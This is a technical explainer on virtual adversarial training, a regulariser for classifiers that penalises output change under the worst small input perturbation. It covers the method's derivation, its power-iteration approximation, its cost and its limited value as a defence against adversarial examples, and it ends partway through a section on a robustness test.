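# Virtual adversarial training as a defence against input perturbations, and its limits

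## What is virtual adversarial training, and what was it made for?

Virtual adversarial training (VAT) trains a classifier so that small changes to its input have little effect on its output. For each training example, the algorithm searches for the small change that would alter the output most, and adds a penalty that grows with the size of that effect. The search doesn't use the correct answer, so the method also works on unlabelled examples. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues proposed it in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (2015) as a remedy for overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples closely but does worse on new ones. Later researchers also used it as a defence against inputs deliberately altered to cause mistakes. Some of the literature conflates these uses, but evidence that VAT reduces overfitting doesn't show that it protects against such inputs.

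### Perturbations and adversarial examples

These classifiers return a probability for every possible label. For a picture of a handwritten digit, one might assign 0.9 to "7", 0.08 to "1" and the rest to the other eight digits. The usual notation for these probabilities is $p(y \mid x, \theta)$, where $x$ is the input as a list of numbers (such as the brightness of each pixel), $y$ is a possible label, and $\theta$ is the set of parameters that training adjusts.

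A perturbation $r$ is a list of numbers added to the input, which is a list of the same length. A norm is a rule for measuring the perturbation's size. The $L_2$ norm is its straight-line length, and the $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single number. The perturbation ball of radius $\epsilon$ contains all perturbations whose norm is at most $\epsilon$. In tests on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, attackers commonly get an $L_\infty$ radius of 8/255, so they may change every colour value by up to 8 steps on its scale of 0 to 255. The original version of VAT uses the $L_2$ norm.

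An adversarial example is an input with a small perturbation that makes the classifier err. Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that leading image networks were vulnerable to perturbations too small for a person to see, and that training against such perturbations lowered test error. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues then made this training fast enough for routine use. Their method, adversarial training, finds the perturbation within a set size limit that most raises the loss against the true label, and trains the network to classify the perturbed input correctly. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) describes the method as a minimax problem, with an inner search for the worst perturbation and an outer search for the parameters that do best against it. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) point out in *Adversarial Training Methods* that the inner search needs labels,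 because the loss it maximises depends on the label.

### Learning from few labels

Labels are expensive because a person usually has to supply each one, while unlabelled pictures or sentences are often nearly free. Semi-supervised learning uses a small labelled set together with a large unlabelled one. Researchers usually test it by taking a fully labelled dataset and discarding most of the labels. In *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018) kept 4,000 labels on CIFAR-10, leaving 41,000 images unlabelled. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, they kept 1,000 labels, leaving 64,932 images unlabelled.

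Unlabelled examples can help because they show where the data lie. If the inputs fall into clusters, a sensible boundary between classes runs through the gaps between them. Consistency regularisation encourages such a boundary by penalising a model for giving different outputs to an input and to an altered copy of it. The methods differ in where the alteration comes from and in what the model's output has to match. The Π-model runs the same input twice through a network with built-in randomness and penalises the difference between the two outputs. Mean Teacher replaces one of the two outputs with that of a steadier network, whose parameters are a running average of the model's past parameters. VAT computes the tiny perturbation that would change the output most and uses it as the alteration.

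Oliver and colleagues rebuilt the Π-model, Mean Teacher and VAT on the same network, gave each 1,000 tuning trials, and measured their error rates on unaltered test images. On CIFAR-10, the error was 20.26% when training on labelled data alone, 16.37% with the Π-model, 15.87% with Mean Teacher and 13.86% with VAT. On SVHN, VAT and Mean Teacher both had an error of about 5.6%, compared with 12.83% for labelled data alone.

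### Why the worst direction and not a random one

An older and simpler method than VAT adds random noise to the input and penalises any change in the output, which smooths the output equally in all directions. In *Virtual Adversarial Training*, Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017) argue that networks are more sensitive in some directions than in others. A model trained to resist random noise can still be fragile in one particular direction, and smoothing equally in all directions makes little sense when the unevenness is mostly in one of them.

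High dimension makes this worse. A 28-by-28 image has 784 pixels, so it is a point in 784-dimensional space. A random perturbation of length $\epsilon$ typically moves the image only about $\epsilon/28$ along any direction chosen beforehand, because 28 is the square root of 784. Random noise therefore barely tests the sensitive direction.

Miyato and colleagues measured the difference with a control, random perturbation training (RPT), which replaces VAT's worst-case perturbation with a random one of the same length. The table gives their test errors in per cent. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits, and the baseline is the same network with neither penalty.

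| Task | Baseline | RPT | VAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, all 60,000 labels | 1.11 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| CIFAR-10, all 50,000 labels | 6.67 | 6.30 | 5.81 |
| MNIST, 100 labels | – | 6.81 | 1.36 |
| SVHN, 1,000 labels | – | 8.41 | 6.83 |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | – | 18.56 | 14.87 |

Random noise helps, but the worst direction helps more, especially on MNIST with only a hundred labels. RPT still did worse on MNIST when Miyato and colleagues averaged over nine random perturbations at every step and tuned the weight of the penalty in RPT's favour, which suggests that noisier training from random directions isn't the only reason for the gap.

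### The penalty and its "virtual" label

To say how much an output has changed, VAT needs a distance between two sets of probabilities. It uses the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}[\,p \,\|\, q\,] = \sum_y p(y)\,\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)},$$

which is zero when $p$ and $q$ agree and positive otherwise. Suppose a two-class model outputs (0.9, 0.1). If a perturbation shifts this to (0.88, 0.12), the divergence is about 0.002. A shift to (0.6, 0.4) gives about 0.23, even though the predicted class is the same in both cases. The penalty thus registers a loss of confidence well before the prediction flips. (KL divergence is not a distance in the strict sense, since swapping $p$ and $q$ changes the answer.)

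In words, VAT minimises the ordinary loss on the labelled examples plus, averaged over all examples with or without labels, the largest KL divergence that any perturbation in the ball can produce:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\; \ell(\mathcal{D}_l,\theta)\;+\;\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{x}\;\max_{\|r\|_2\le\epsilon}\;\mathrm{KL}\big[\,p(y\mid x,\hat\theta)\;\big\|\;p(y\mid x+r,\theta)\,\big].$$

Here $\ell$ is the usual loss on the labelled set $\mathcal{D}_l$, $N$ is the total number of examples, $\alpha$ sets the weight of the penalty, and $\hat\theta$ is the current parameter values, which the algorithm holds fixed while computing an update. There is no exact formula for the maximising $r$, so the algorithm approximates it.

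VAT differs from adversarial training in the first distribution inside the KL term. Ideally, this would be the true label probabilities, so that the perturbed output is required to stay near them. Adversarial training does this using the known label. Unlabelled examples have none, so Miyato and colleagues use the model's own current prediction instead, reasoning that it should be close to the truth once there are enough labelled examples. *Adversarial Lipschitz Regularization* (2019) explains that these substitute labels are called "virtual" because the network being trained assigns them itself.

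If the model's prediction is wrong, the label made from it is wrong too. The penalty only makes predictions stable, whether right or wrong, so corrections have to come from the labelled examples. Miyato and colleagues illustrate this with 8 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled points in a plane. Early in training, the classifier gave different answers to points in the same cluster, and the penalty was high wherever the classifier's boundary cut through the data. Later, the boundary moved off the points, and the labelled points determined which answer the rest of their cluster received.

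The penalty is also zero for a useless model that gives the same output for every input. The 2015 preprint notes that the penalty is close to zero at the start of training for this reason, and warns that a smooth model is not necessarily a good one. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, used a penalty of the same form. When they let each update adjust the target prediction along with the perturbed one, and had no other fixed targets for the unlabelled images, their model learned to assign equal probability to every class for those images and scored near chance on test images. Holding $\hat\theta$ fixed prevented this, though Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, found that whether it was fixed made no difference in their own set-up.

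### From preprint to journal

Miyato and colleagues first posted the work in July 2015. The introduction opens with the problem of overfitting, which the experiments then address. One experiment used only 16 training points in a space of 100 dimensions, few enough for an ordinary network to draw a plainly wrong boundary. In another, a network trained with the method on 1,000 SVHN labels reached a test error of 24.63%, compared with 36.02% for the best earlier semi-supervised method in the paper's comparison.

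The longer version dates from 2017 and appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence* in 2018. The print issue is dated 2019, so papers cite the article under different years; *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (2026) uses 2019. This version extended the preprint's comparison with RPT to more datasets and added an optional term that rewards confident predictions. It also reversed the sign of "local distributional smoothness" (LDS). The preprint defines LDS as minus the KL divergence, so a high value means a smooth model. The journal article drops the minus sign, so a smooth model has a low LDS.

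The method is still used for its original purpose. *CPDA* (2026), a paper on adapting time-series classifiers to new data sources, adds the same penalty to keep predictions smooth around each sample. It cites a 2018 paper as the source of the penalty, which is three years later than the preprint.

### Regulariser or defence

A regulariser is anything added to training to make a model do better on new data. Clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly, measures whether it works. The measure for a defence is accuracy under attack, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly both before and after the attack.

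High accuracy on clean images does not show that a semi-supervised method, VAT included, can withstand an attack. Carmon and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on 50,000 labelled images and 500,000 more labelled by an earlier model, with no protection against perturbations. It reached 96.4% accuracy on clean images but 0% under attack at radius 8/255.

Miyato and colleagues presented VAT mainly as a regulariser. They chose the radius $\epsilon$ for accuracy on held-out clean images. On CIFAR-10, the best radius was so large that the perturbed images were almost unrecognisable, which makes it an unlikely choice for defending against attacks meant to go unnoticed. The journal article includes a robustness test, but it uses the kind of perturbation that VAT trains on. Uesato and colleagues describe VAT as designed for standard semi-supervised learning, and they had to adapt it before comparing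 it with their own defence.

Still, there is good reason to expect virtual adversarial training to give some protection. If an attack succeeds, either the classifier already had the clean input wrong or the perturbation changed its prediction. So the error under attack can be no larger than the clean error plus the share of inputs whose prediction some perturbation in the ball can change. Uesato and colleagues build on this split because the second part does not involve labels, and it is often the larger one. They cite an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model with 87% clean accuracy and 46% under attack, so changed predictions account for at least 41 points of its error. *Robust Alignment* (2026) justifies using consistency regularisation for robustness in the same way, arguing that stability around natural inputs should not inherently require labels.

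VAT's penalty acts on that second part. But the argument covers only perturbations inside the ball, and it requires the worst of them, which VAT only approximates. A misspelt word or an extra link in a citation network may lie far outside the ball. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) still classes VAT as a defence, but notes that it was extended to text as a regularisation method.

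### Two meanings of "virtual"

For Miyato and colleagues it is the label that is virtual. In some later work on language it is the example.

The second usage arose because words cannot be changed by small amounts. Language models do, however, turn each word into an embedding, a list of numbers, which can be perturbed. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, add small perturbations to the embeddings and call the results "virtual" adversarial examples, since they need not correspond to any actual words. They choose perturbations that maximise the ordinary loss against the true label, then train the model to minimise that loss. Li and Qiu (2020), in *TAVAT*, do likewise with their method TA-VAT, which sizes the perturbation word by word, and they acknowledge that their sense of the term is "slightly different" from Miyato's. Both methods are in substance label-based adversarial training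 in embedding space, and that is the safer name for them. Neither was primarily a security measure. Zhu and colleagues say that they turn away from the security benefits to study generalisation, and both papers lead with higher scores on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests.

Methods that perturb embeddings can fit either meaning of the term. *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models* (2020) introduces ALUM, which also perturbs embeddings but keeps Miyato's label-free penalty. The paper reports that this works better than the labelled kind, especially where labels are noisy. It gives the example of a model learning to fill in a hidden word, where the original word counts as the correct answer although several others might fit equally well. The sure way to tell the methods apart is to check whether the inner maximisation uses the true label $y$. FreeLB and TA-VAT use it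 and ALUM does not, yet the 2022 survey of language defences classes both TA-VAT and ALUM as virtual adversarial training.

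## How is the worst perturbation found and the penalty computed?

VAT's penalty requires finding the worst perturbation in the ball for every example in every training step. A thorough search would take many passes through the network each time, so Miyato and colleagues approximate the divergence near each example with a quadratic function. Linear algebra gives the maximum of this function directly, and one extra gradient computation is usually enough to estimate where it lies.

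### Why an ordinary gradient step fails

The gradient of a function is the list of its slopes, one for each input number, and it points in the direction where the function rises fastest. Gradients take little compute in neural networks because backpropagation computes all the slopes in one backward pass. Adversarial training uses backpropagation to find the gradient $g$ of the loss against the true label, then moves the input a distance $\epsilon$ along it, so the perturbation is $r = \epsilon\, g/\|g\|_2$.

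The same step gets nowhere in VAT. Let $D(r)$ be the KL divergence between the model's output at $x$ and its output at $x+r$, with the same parameters in both. $D$ is zero at $r=0$ and never falls below zero, so $r=0$ is the bottom of a valley, where the ground is level in every direction. The algebra agrees:

$$\nabla D(0) = -\sum_y p(y\mid x)\,\nabla_x \log p(y\mid x) = -\nabla_x \sum_y p(y\mid x) = -\nabla_x 1 = 0.$$

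The probabilities add up to one at every input, so their slopes sum to zero. Adversarial training avoids this problem because its loss compares the output with the true label, and that loss generally has a nonzero slope at the unperturbed input.

### Curvature and the top eigenvector

With no slope to follow, VAT uses the curvature. For small $r$, the second-order Taylor expansion of the divergence is

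$$D(r) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, r^{\top} H\, r,$$

where $H$, the Hessian, is the table of second derivatives of $D$ at $r=0$, with one row and one column for each input number. The valley is steeper in some directions than in others, and $H$ records how steep it is in each.

$H$ also has an explicit form, which makes it easier to see what the penalty measures. Writing $g_y$ for the gradient of $\log p(y\mid x)$ with respect to the input,

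$$H = \sum_y p(y\mid x)\; g_y\, g_y^{\top}.$$

Statisticians call this the Fisher information matrix, in this case of the input rather than of the model's parameters. Abbas, Kivinen and Raiko (2016) drew the connection to VAT in *Understanding Regularization by Virtual Adversarial Training, Ladder Networks and Others*, and Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) give a full derivation in *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*. Differentiating $\log p$ twice produces two terms. One of them adds up, over all the labels, to the second derivative of the constant 1 and so vanishes. The other leaves the matrix above. It follows that

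$$r^{\top} H\, r = \sum_y p(y\mid x)\,(g_y\cdot r)^2,$$

which is, to first order, the average squared change in the log-probabilities, weighted by the model's own probabilities. No label appears in it.

The best direction now follows from the eigenvectors of $H$. An eigenvector is a direction that a matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which the matrix stretches it. $H$ is symmetric, so it has a full set of eigenvectors $u_1, u_2, \dots$ at right angles to one another. Let their eigenvalues be $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots \ge 0$. If a perturbation has components $c_1, c_2, \dots$ along them, then

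$$D(r) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lambda_1 c_1^2 + \lambda_2 c_2^2 + \dots\right), \qquad c_1^2 + c_2^2 + \dots \le \epsilon^2.$$

Any length spent on a direction other than $u_1$ earns a smaller return, so the maximum puts all of it on $u_1$:

$$r_{\text{vadv}} \approx \pm\,\epsilon\, u_1, \qquad \max_{\|r\|_2\le\epsilon} D(r) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\epsilon^2 \lambda_1.$$

For small $\epsilon$, then, VAT penalises the top eigenvalue of $H$ at every training input.

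### A worked example

Take a logistic model with two inputs and two classes. It computes a score $z = w\cdot x + b$ and gives the first class the probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The Hessian is $p(1-p)\,w w^{\top}$, and the penalty is approximately $\tfrac12\, p(1-p)\,\epsilon^2\|w\|_2^2$, a formula that Miyato and colleagues give in the 2015 preprint. Let the weights be $w=(3,4)$, which have length 5, and let the input lie exactly on the decision boundary, so that $p=0.5$. Then

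$$H = 0.25\begin{pmatrix} 9 & 12\\ 12 & 16\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2.25 & 3\\ 3 & 4\end{pmatrix}.$$

The largest eigenvalue is $0.25\times 25 = 6.25$, and its eigenvector is $(0.6, 0.8)$, the direction of the weights. The other eigenvalue is zero, because moving the input parallel to the decision boundary leaves the score unchanged.

With $\epsilon=0.1$, the worst perturbation is $(0.06, 0.08)$. It raises the score by 0.5 and the probability from 0.5 to about 0.62. The quadratic approximation gives a penalty of $\tfrac12\times 0.01\times 6.25 = 0.0313$. The exact KL divergence is 0.0309, so the approximation is good at this radius.

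If the input moves to where the model is 99% sure, the weights stay the same, but $p(1-p)$ falls from 0.25 to 0.0099. This lowers the top eigenvalue to about 0.25 and the penalty to about 0.0012, roughly a twenty-fifth of the penalty for an undecided prediction. The penalty is the same whether or not the prediction is right, because the formula doesn't use the true label. Training can lower the penalty by shrinking the weights, which flattens the model everywhere, or by moving the decision boundary away from the data, which makes the model's predictions on the data more confident.

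The same effect appears in networks with many classes. Zhang and colleagues prove that the top eigenvalue is at most $2\max_k p_k(1-p_k)$ times the square of the largest factor by which the network stretches a change in the input when mapping it to class scores. If one class has nearly all the probability, $2\max_k p_k(1-p_k)$ is close to zero.

In *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Suppressing the Largest Eigenvalue of Fisher Information*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) also try to reduce the top eigenvalue, but they argue that overconfident predictions are the vulnerable ones. Since the eigenvalue is hard to compute, they penalise the trace, which is the sum of all the eigenvalues and so can't be smaller than the largest. To make the matrix smaller, they also replace the Fisher matrix of the input with that of the output probabilities. Its trace is $\sum_k 1/p_k$, which in the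 logistic example rises from 4 at $p=0.5$ to about 101 at $p=0.99$, while VAT's eigenvalue falls by the same factor of 25. This switch leads to a different conclusion about confidence because the output matrix leaves out how far a change in the input can move the probabilities. When the model is confident, a given change in the score barely moves them, and this more than offsets the growth of $1/p_k$.

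The logistic case also shows how VAT differs from weight decay, which penalises large weights directly. For a linear regression, the VAT penalty is proportional to $\|w\|_2^2$, the same form as weight decay. But if each weight is rewritten as the cube of another parameter, weight decay on the new parameters becomes a different penalty, while VAT's stays the same because it depends only on how the model maps inputs to outputs.

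### Finding the eigenvector without the matrix

For a real network, $H$ is too large to use directly. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so its Hessian has about 9.4 million entries, and each image has a different Hessian. The time to compute the eigenvectors grows with the cube of the number of values in the image.

Power iteration only requires multiplying vectors by $H$. It starts from a random vector $d$ of length 1, multiplies it by $H$, rescales the result to length 1 and repeats. Each multiplication scales the component along each eigenvector by its eigenvalue, so the component along $u_1$ grows relative to all the others. After $K$ rounds, the ratio of the component along $u_2$ to the one along $u_1$ has been multiplied by $(\lambda_2/\lambda_1)^K$. The method fails if $d$ starts exactly perpendicular to $u_1$, but this practically never happens with a random vector.

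The product $Hd$ can be had without $H$ itself. The Hessian describes how the gradient of $D$ changes as $r$ changes, so it is enough to compare the gradient at two nearby points, $r=\xi d$ and $r=0$, where $\xi$ is a very small number:

$$Hd \approx \frac{\nabla D(\xi d) - \nabla D(0)}{\xi} = \frac{\nabla D(\xi d)}{\xi}.$$

The vanishing gradient at $r=0$, which ruled out the ordinary gradient step, now saves a computation. VAT takes a tiny step off the valley floor in a random direction and measures the slope there. The slope leans towards the steepest wall of the valley. Dividing by $\xi$ is unnecessary, since the next operation rescales the vector anyway, so each round of power iteration comes down to

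$$d \leftarrow \frac{\nabla D(\xi d)}{\|\nabla D(\xi d)\|_2}.$$

In the logistic example with $p=0.5$, suppose the random vector is $d=(1,0)$. With $\xi=10^{-6}$, the gradient at $\xi d$ is about $10^{-6}\times(2.25, 3)$, which rescales to $(0.6, 0.8)$. One round finds the exact eigenvector because only one eigenvalue is above zero.

Miyato and colleagues set $\xi$ to $10^{-6}$ in all the experiments in the journal article. This finite-difference step must be small enough for the quadratic approximation to hold but large enough that rounding errors don't dominate the result.

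There are other ways to compute the eigenvector. The 2015 preprint mentions a known method for computing $Hd$ exactly, which Miyato and colleagues did not use because it was awkward to program in some deep-learning software at the time. *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric* (Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues, 2018) uses the same eigenvector to construct an attack and multiplies by $H$ using its explicit form, which requires a separate gradient for each class. On CIFAR-10, the attack took 1.49 seconds when they built and decomposed the full matrix and 0.28 seconds with power iteration. On ImageNet, which has much larger images and 1,000 classes, using the full matrix was infeasible.

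*Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (2026), by Wei, Zhang and colleagues, avoids iteration. With $C$ classes, $H$ is a sum of only $C$ simple terms, so its top eigenvector can be computed exactly from a $C$-by-$C$ matrix. This again takes one gradient per class, which is 10 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for Tiny-ImageNet, the largest of their three datasets. VAT's finite difference takes one gradient per round regardless of the number of classes. Wei and colleagues use their perturbation in ordinary adversarial training with true labels, so their robustness results are not evidence about VAT.

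### The algorithm

With one round of power iteration, a training step goes as follows.

1. Draw a batch of labelled examples for the ordinary loss and a batch of examples, labelled or not, for the penalty. Run the network on each input $x$ in the second batch and store its output $p(y\mid x,\hat\theta)$ as a fixed target.
2. For each $x$, draw a random vector $d$ from a Gaussian distribution and rescale it to length 1.
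3. Run the network on the probe $x+\xi d$, with $\xi$ around $10^{-6}$. Compute the KL divergence between the target and this output, and backpropagate to the input to get the gradient $g$.
4. Set $r_{\text{vadv}} = \epsilon\, g/\|g\|_2$. (For more rounds, set $d = g/\|g\|_2$ and repeat step 3 before doing this.)
5. Run the network on $x + r_{\text{vadv}}$ and compute the KL divergence between the target and the new output. The average over the batch is the penalty.
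6. Backpropagate the penalty to the parameters, treating both the target and $r_{\text{vadv}}$ as constants. Multiply the result by $\alpha$, add the gradient of the ordinary loss on the labelled batch, and update the parameters.

The probe used to find the direction has length $\xi$, and the perturbation that the model then has to withstand has length $\epsilon$. The algorithm printed in the journal article leaves out the factor $\epsilon$ in step 4, although the equation in the text includes it. *Negative sampling in semi-supervised learning* (2020), by Chen, Shah and Kyrillidis, gives a three-line version that includes the factor. It draws a small random probe, takes the gradient of the divergence there, and rescales that gradient to length $\epsilon$.

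VAT uses the quadratic approximation only to choose the perturbation's direction. Step 5 computes the actual divergence at the perturbed input. A poor approximation can therefore make VAT pick a perturbation that isn't the worst, but it doesn't introduce error into the divergence computed for that perturbation.

Step 6 simplifies the derivative by treating both the perturbation and the target as constants. The perturbation actually depends on the parameters, because different networks are sensitive to different perturbations, and a complete derivative would include this dependence. In the 2015 preprint, Miyato and colleagues tried to include it and found it so erratic that the penalty no longer regularised effectively. Ignoring it gave smoother models and better results on new data, and fixing the target as well improved the results further. By Danskin's theorem, the derivative of a maximum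 equals the derivative with the maximising point held fixed, provided that the maximiser is exact and unique. VAT only approximates the maximiser, so the theorem supports the shortcut without fully justifying it.

### What it costs

Backpropagation accounts for most of the computation. Each of the $K$ rounds of power iteration takes one backpropagation, and the gradients of the penalty and the ordinary loss take one each, for a total of $K+2$. With $K=1$ the total is three, and Miyato and colleagues put the computation at no more than three times that of training without the penalty.

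That figure assumes that the loss and the penalty use batches of the same size. In semi-supervised learning, the penalty usually uses a larger batch. For CIFAR-10, each update in the journal article used 32 labelled images for the loss and 128 images for the penalty. The penalty requires two backpropagations per image, so each update took $32 + 2\times128 = 288$ single-image backpropagations, nine times the 32 required for the loss alone.

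### The sign of the perturbation

An eigenvector determines a direction only up to sign. The quadratic approximation has the same value at $r$ and $-r$, so it can't show which is worse, although the true divergence can differ between them. In VAT, the sign depends on the random starting vector $d$, and the perturbation leans towards whichever of $u_1$ and $-u_1$ is closer to $d$.

Kim, Choi and Kim (2019) raise this point in *Understanding and Improving Virtual Adversarial Training* and prove that, in a two-class logistic model, the truly worst small perturbation always points towards the decision boundary, unless the input is already on it. The table compares the two signs in the example above, with weights $(3,4)$.

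| Probability $p$ | Radius $\epsilon$ | Approximation $\tfrac12\epsilon^2\lambda_1$ | Exact KL, worse sign | Exact KL, other sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.0313 | 0.0309 | 0.0309 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.0012 | 0.0015 | 0.0011 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 3.13 | 1.81 | 1.81 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.04 |

The sign hardly matters at a radius of 0.1, but at a radius of 1, for the confident prediction, the wrong sign gives a divergence about one-twentieth as large as the right sign does. Kim and colleagues correct this by computing the divergence for both signs and keeping the larger, which needs no labels. They report that the change improves VAT. Their full method also adds a loss on artificial examples near the decision boundary, so the sign check alone can't explain why it reached a similar accuracy to VAT's on MNIST in about a seventh of the training epochs (passes through the data). The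 attack by Zhao and colleagues picks the sign that raises the loss against the true label, which VAT can't do for unlabelled examples.

VAT works without the check partly because it draws a new random vector each time it processes an example, so over many epochs each input receives perturbations of both signs in roughly equal numbers.

### The roles of $\epsilon$ and $\alpha$

Putting the approximation into VAT's training objective gives

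$$\ell(\mathcal{D}_l,\theta) + \tfrac12\,\alpha\,\epsilon^2\cdot\frac1N\sum_x \lambda_1(x,\theta).$$

For small radii, the weighted penalty depends on $\alpha$ and $\epsilon$ only through the product $\alpha\epsilon^2$, so doubling $\epsilon$ has nearly the same effect as quadrupling $\alpha$. In the logistic example at $p=0.5$, a radius of 0.2 with $\alpha=1$ gives an exact penalty of 0.120, and a radius of 0.1 with $\alpha=4$ gives 0.124. Miyato and colleagues therefore recommend tuning $\epsilon$ first. They fixed $\alpha$ at 1 for all their benchmark results after finding that this value worked best on MNIST.

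The equivalence breaks down as the radius $\epsilon$ grows, and the radius matters more than $\alpha$ for a defence. A larger $\alpha$ puts more weight on what happens close to the input, while a larger $\epsilon$ tests points further away. In the last row of the table, the input that the model classifies with 99% confidence lies about 0.92 from the decision boundary. A perturbation of length 1 takes it across, and the probability drops from 0.99 to 0.40. The quadratic formula predicts only about a seventh of the true divergence, because it uses only the curvature at the starting point. The penalty on confident predictions is therefore small only when the radius is small, and it doesn't mean that such predictions are safe from larger perturbations.

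Zhang and colleagues provide similar evidence from a real network. They used the average top eigenvalue to measure a network's sensitivity, and compared an ordinary image classifier with one trained on examples from the Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack. The training lowered the eigenvalue from 2.38 to 0.82 and the success rate of CW attacks from 94% to 30%. Despite the lower eigenvalue, projected gradient descent, an attack that takes many small gradient steps inside the ball, still succeeded 87% of the time. The researchers attribute this to the difference between the attacks used in training and testing.

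They also measured the error of the quadratic approximation directly, on 500 CIFAR-10 images and four adversarially trained networks. With no pixel value changed by more than 8/255, the error averaged between 0.00003 and 0.0017, which they conclude is negligible in practice. This is only partly reassuring for VAT, because they compare the error with the top eigenvalue and not with the divergence itself, so the percentage error remains unknown. Their theoretical bound on the error also grows with the cube of the perturbation's length, and VAT's best radius on CIFAR-10 was large.

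### What random perturbations penalise instead

RPT, the control with random perturbations, is the same algorithm with no rounds of power iteration, so $K=0$. The approximation shows what this changes. A random perturbation of length $\epsilon$ in $d$ dimensions has, on average, an equal share $\epsilon^2/d$ of its squared length along each eigenvector. Its expected penalty is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\,[D(r)] \approx \frac{\epsilon^2}{2d}\,(\lambda_1+\lambda_2+\dots+\lambda_d).$$

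RPT penalises the sum of the eigenvalues, while VAT penalises only the largest. Abbas and colleagues derived this for models with Gaussian outputs, where the sum equals an older penalty on the squared derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. The journal article on VAT takes this comparison from their work.

The logistic example has two dimensions and one non-zero eigenvalue, so a random direction gives an average penalty of 0.0156, half of VAT's 0.0313. If the input had 784 dimensions, like an MNIST image, and the same single non-zero eigenvalue of 6.25, the average would be 0.00004. A larger $\alpha$ could offset this on average, but the penalty would still vary greatly between random draws.

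Miyato and colleagues measured this noise in the gradients that update the parameters. On MNIST, the noise relative to the average gradient was up to three times as large for RPT as for VAT. In their fairer comparison, they averaged over nine random perturbations, which cuts the noise by a factor of three. This didn't close the gap between the two methods, so they conclude that taking the maximum matters in its own right.

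The spectral argument doesn't fully explain this result. If one eigenvalue is much larger than all the others, as the researchers believe was true in their experiments, then the sum of the eigenvalues is nearly equal to the largest, and at small radii the two methods penalise almost the same quantity on different scales. For MNIST, RPT would then need an $\alpha$ of about 784 to match VAT's strength, but the best value they found was 7. The comparison used a radius of 2, which may well be too large for the quadratic approximation, and at that distance random and worst-case perturbations test quite different parts of the model's behaviour.

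### When one iteration is enough

One round of power iteration works well when the top eigenvalue $\lambda_1$ is much larger than the second, $\lambda_2$. If $\lambda_2$ is a tenth of $\lambda_1$, multiplying by $H$ once cuts the component along $u_2$, relative to the component along $u_1$, to a tenth of what it was. If the two eigenvalues are nearly equal, this ratio barely changes.

Miyato and colleagues tested this by training models with different values of $K$ and comparing their penalties. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the penalty changed markedly between $K=0$ and $K=1$ and then levelled off. The test error on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels stayed between 14.18% and 14.25% for $K=1$, $2$ and $4$. They infer that $\lambda_1$ was far larger than $\lambda_2$.

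The results are also compatible with eigenvalues that are closer in size. As Zhang and colleagues note, $H$ can't have more non-zero eigenvalues than there are classes, and because the probabilities add up to one, the limit is one fewer. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, at most nine of the 3,072 eigenvalues are above zero. The first multiplication by $H$ removes the part of the random vector outside those nine directions, which is nearly all of it. The largest eigenvalue then needs to exceed the others only modestly for one round to work well. Suppose there are two non-zero eigenvalues, one twice as large as the other, and the random vector has equal components along both. One round gives a direction that achieves 90% of the maximum, and a second raises this only to 97%. With two classes there is a single non-zero eigenvalue, and one round finds its direction exactly, up to sign and numerical error.

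Confusing the directions of two close eigenvalues barely changes the penalty, because both directions change the output by nearly the same amount. With many classes and several moderately large eigenvalues, a single round can return a blend of directions that changes the output much less than the worst direction does. Miyato and colleagues caution that a dominant eigenvalue is not guaranteed, and that one round may be too few for some datasets and models. One can check this by computing the penalty on a trained model with $K=1$ and again with a larger $K$. If the penalty clearly rises, one round was missing the worst direction.

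## How much robustness does it give against the kind of perturbation it trains on?

VAT makes a network much harder to fool with small perturbations found by VAT's own search, but it protects less well against a more thorough search of the same ball. Most of the evidence on this comes from two 2019 papers that reimplemented VAT as a baseline for their own defences. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, a network trained with the one-step penalty had about 39% accuracy under attack. A version trained with a ten-step search, all 50,000 labels and 500,000 extra unlabelled images reached 56.5%.

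### The original image results

Miyato and colleagues' benchmark tables give errors on clean test images, so they are evidence only about regularisation. On MNIST with all 60,000 labels, the same network had an error of 0.84% with RPT, 0.79% with $L_\infty$ adversarial training, 0.71% with $L_2$ adversarial training and 0.64% with VAT. The difference between the last two is about seven test images in 10,000, and their standard deviations across runs were 0.05 and 0.03 points, so it could easily be due to chance. Still, VAT did at least as well as a method that uses the true label to choose its perturbations.

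With 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels, VAT's error was 14.18% on the larger of two networks. Adding a term that rewards confident predictions lowered the error to 13.15%, and also randomly shifting and flipping the training images lowered it to 10.55%. The choice of network mattered as much. With all 50,000 labels, VAT's error was 5.81%, while the deeper networks ResNet and DenseNet had already reached 4.62% and 3.46% without VAT.

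### The one robustness test

The same article includes one test of robustness, in which Miyato and colleagues trained two CIFAR-10 networks, one with VAT and one without. They ran VAT's search on each network to make two perturbed copies of every test picture, then had both networks classify both copies. Testing on both copies matters because a perturbation made for one network may target a weakness that the other doesn't have. A network tested only on perturbations made for the other could look robust for that reason alone.

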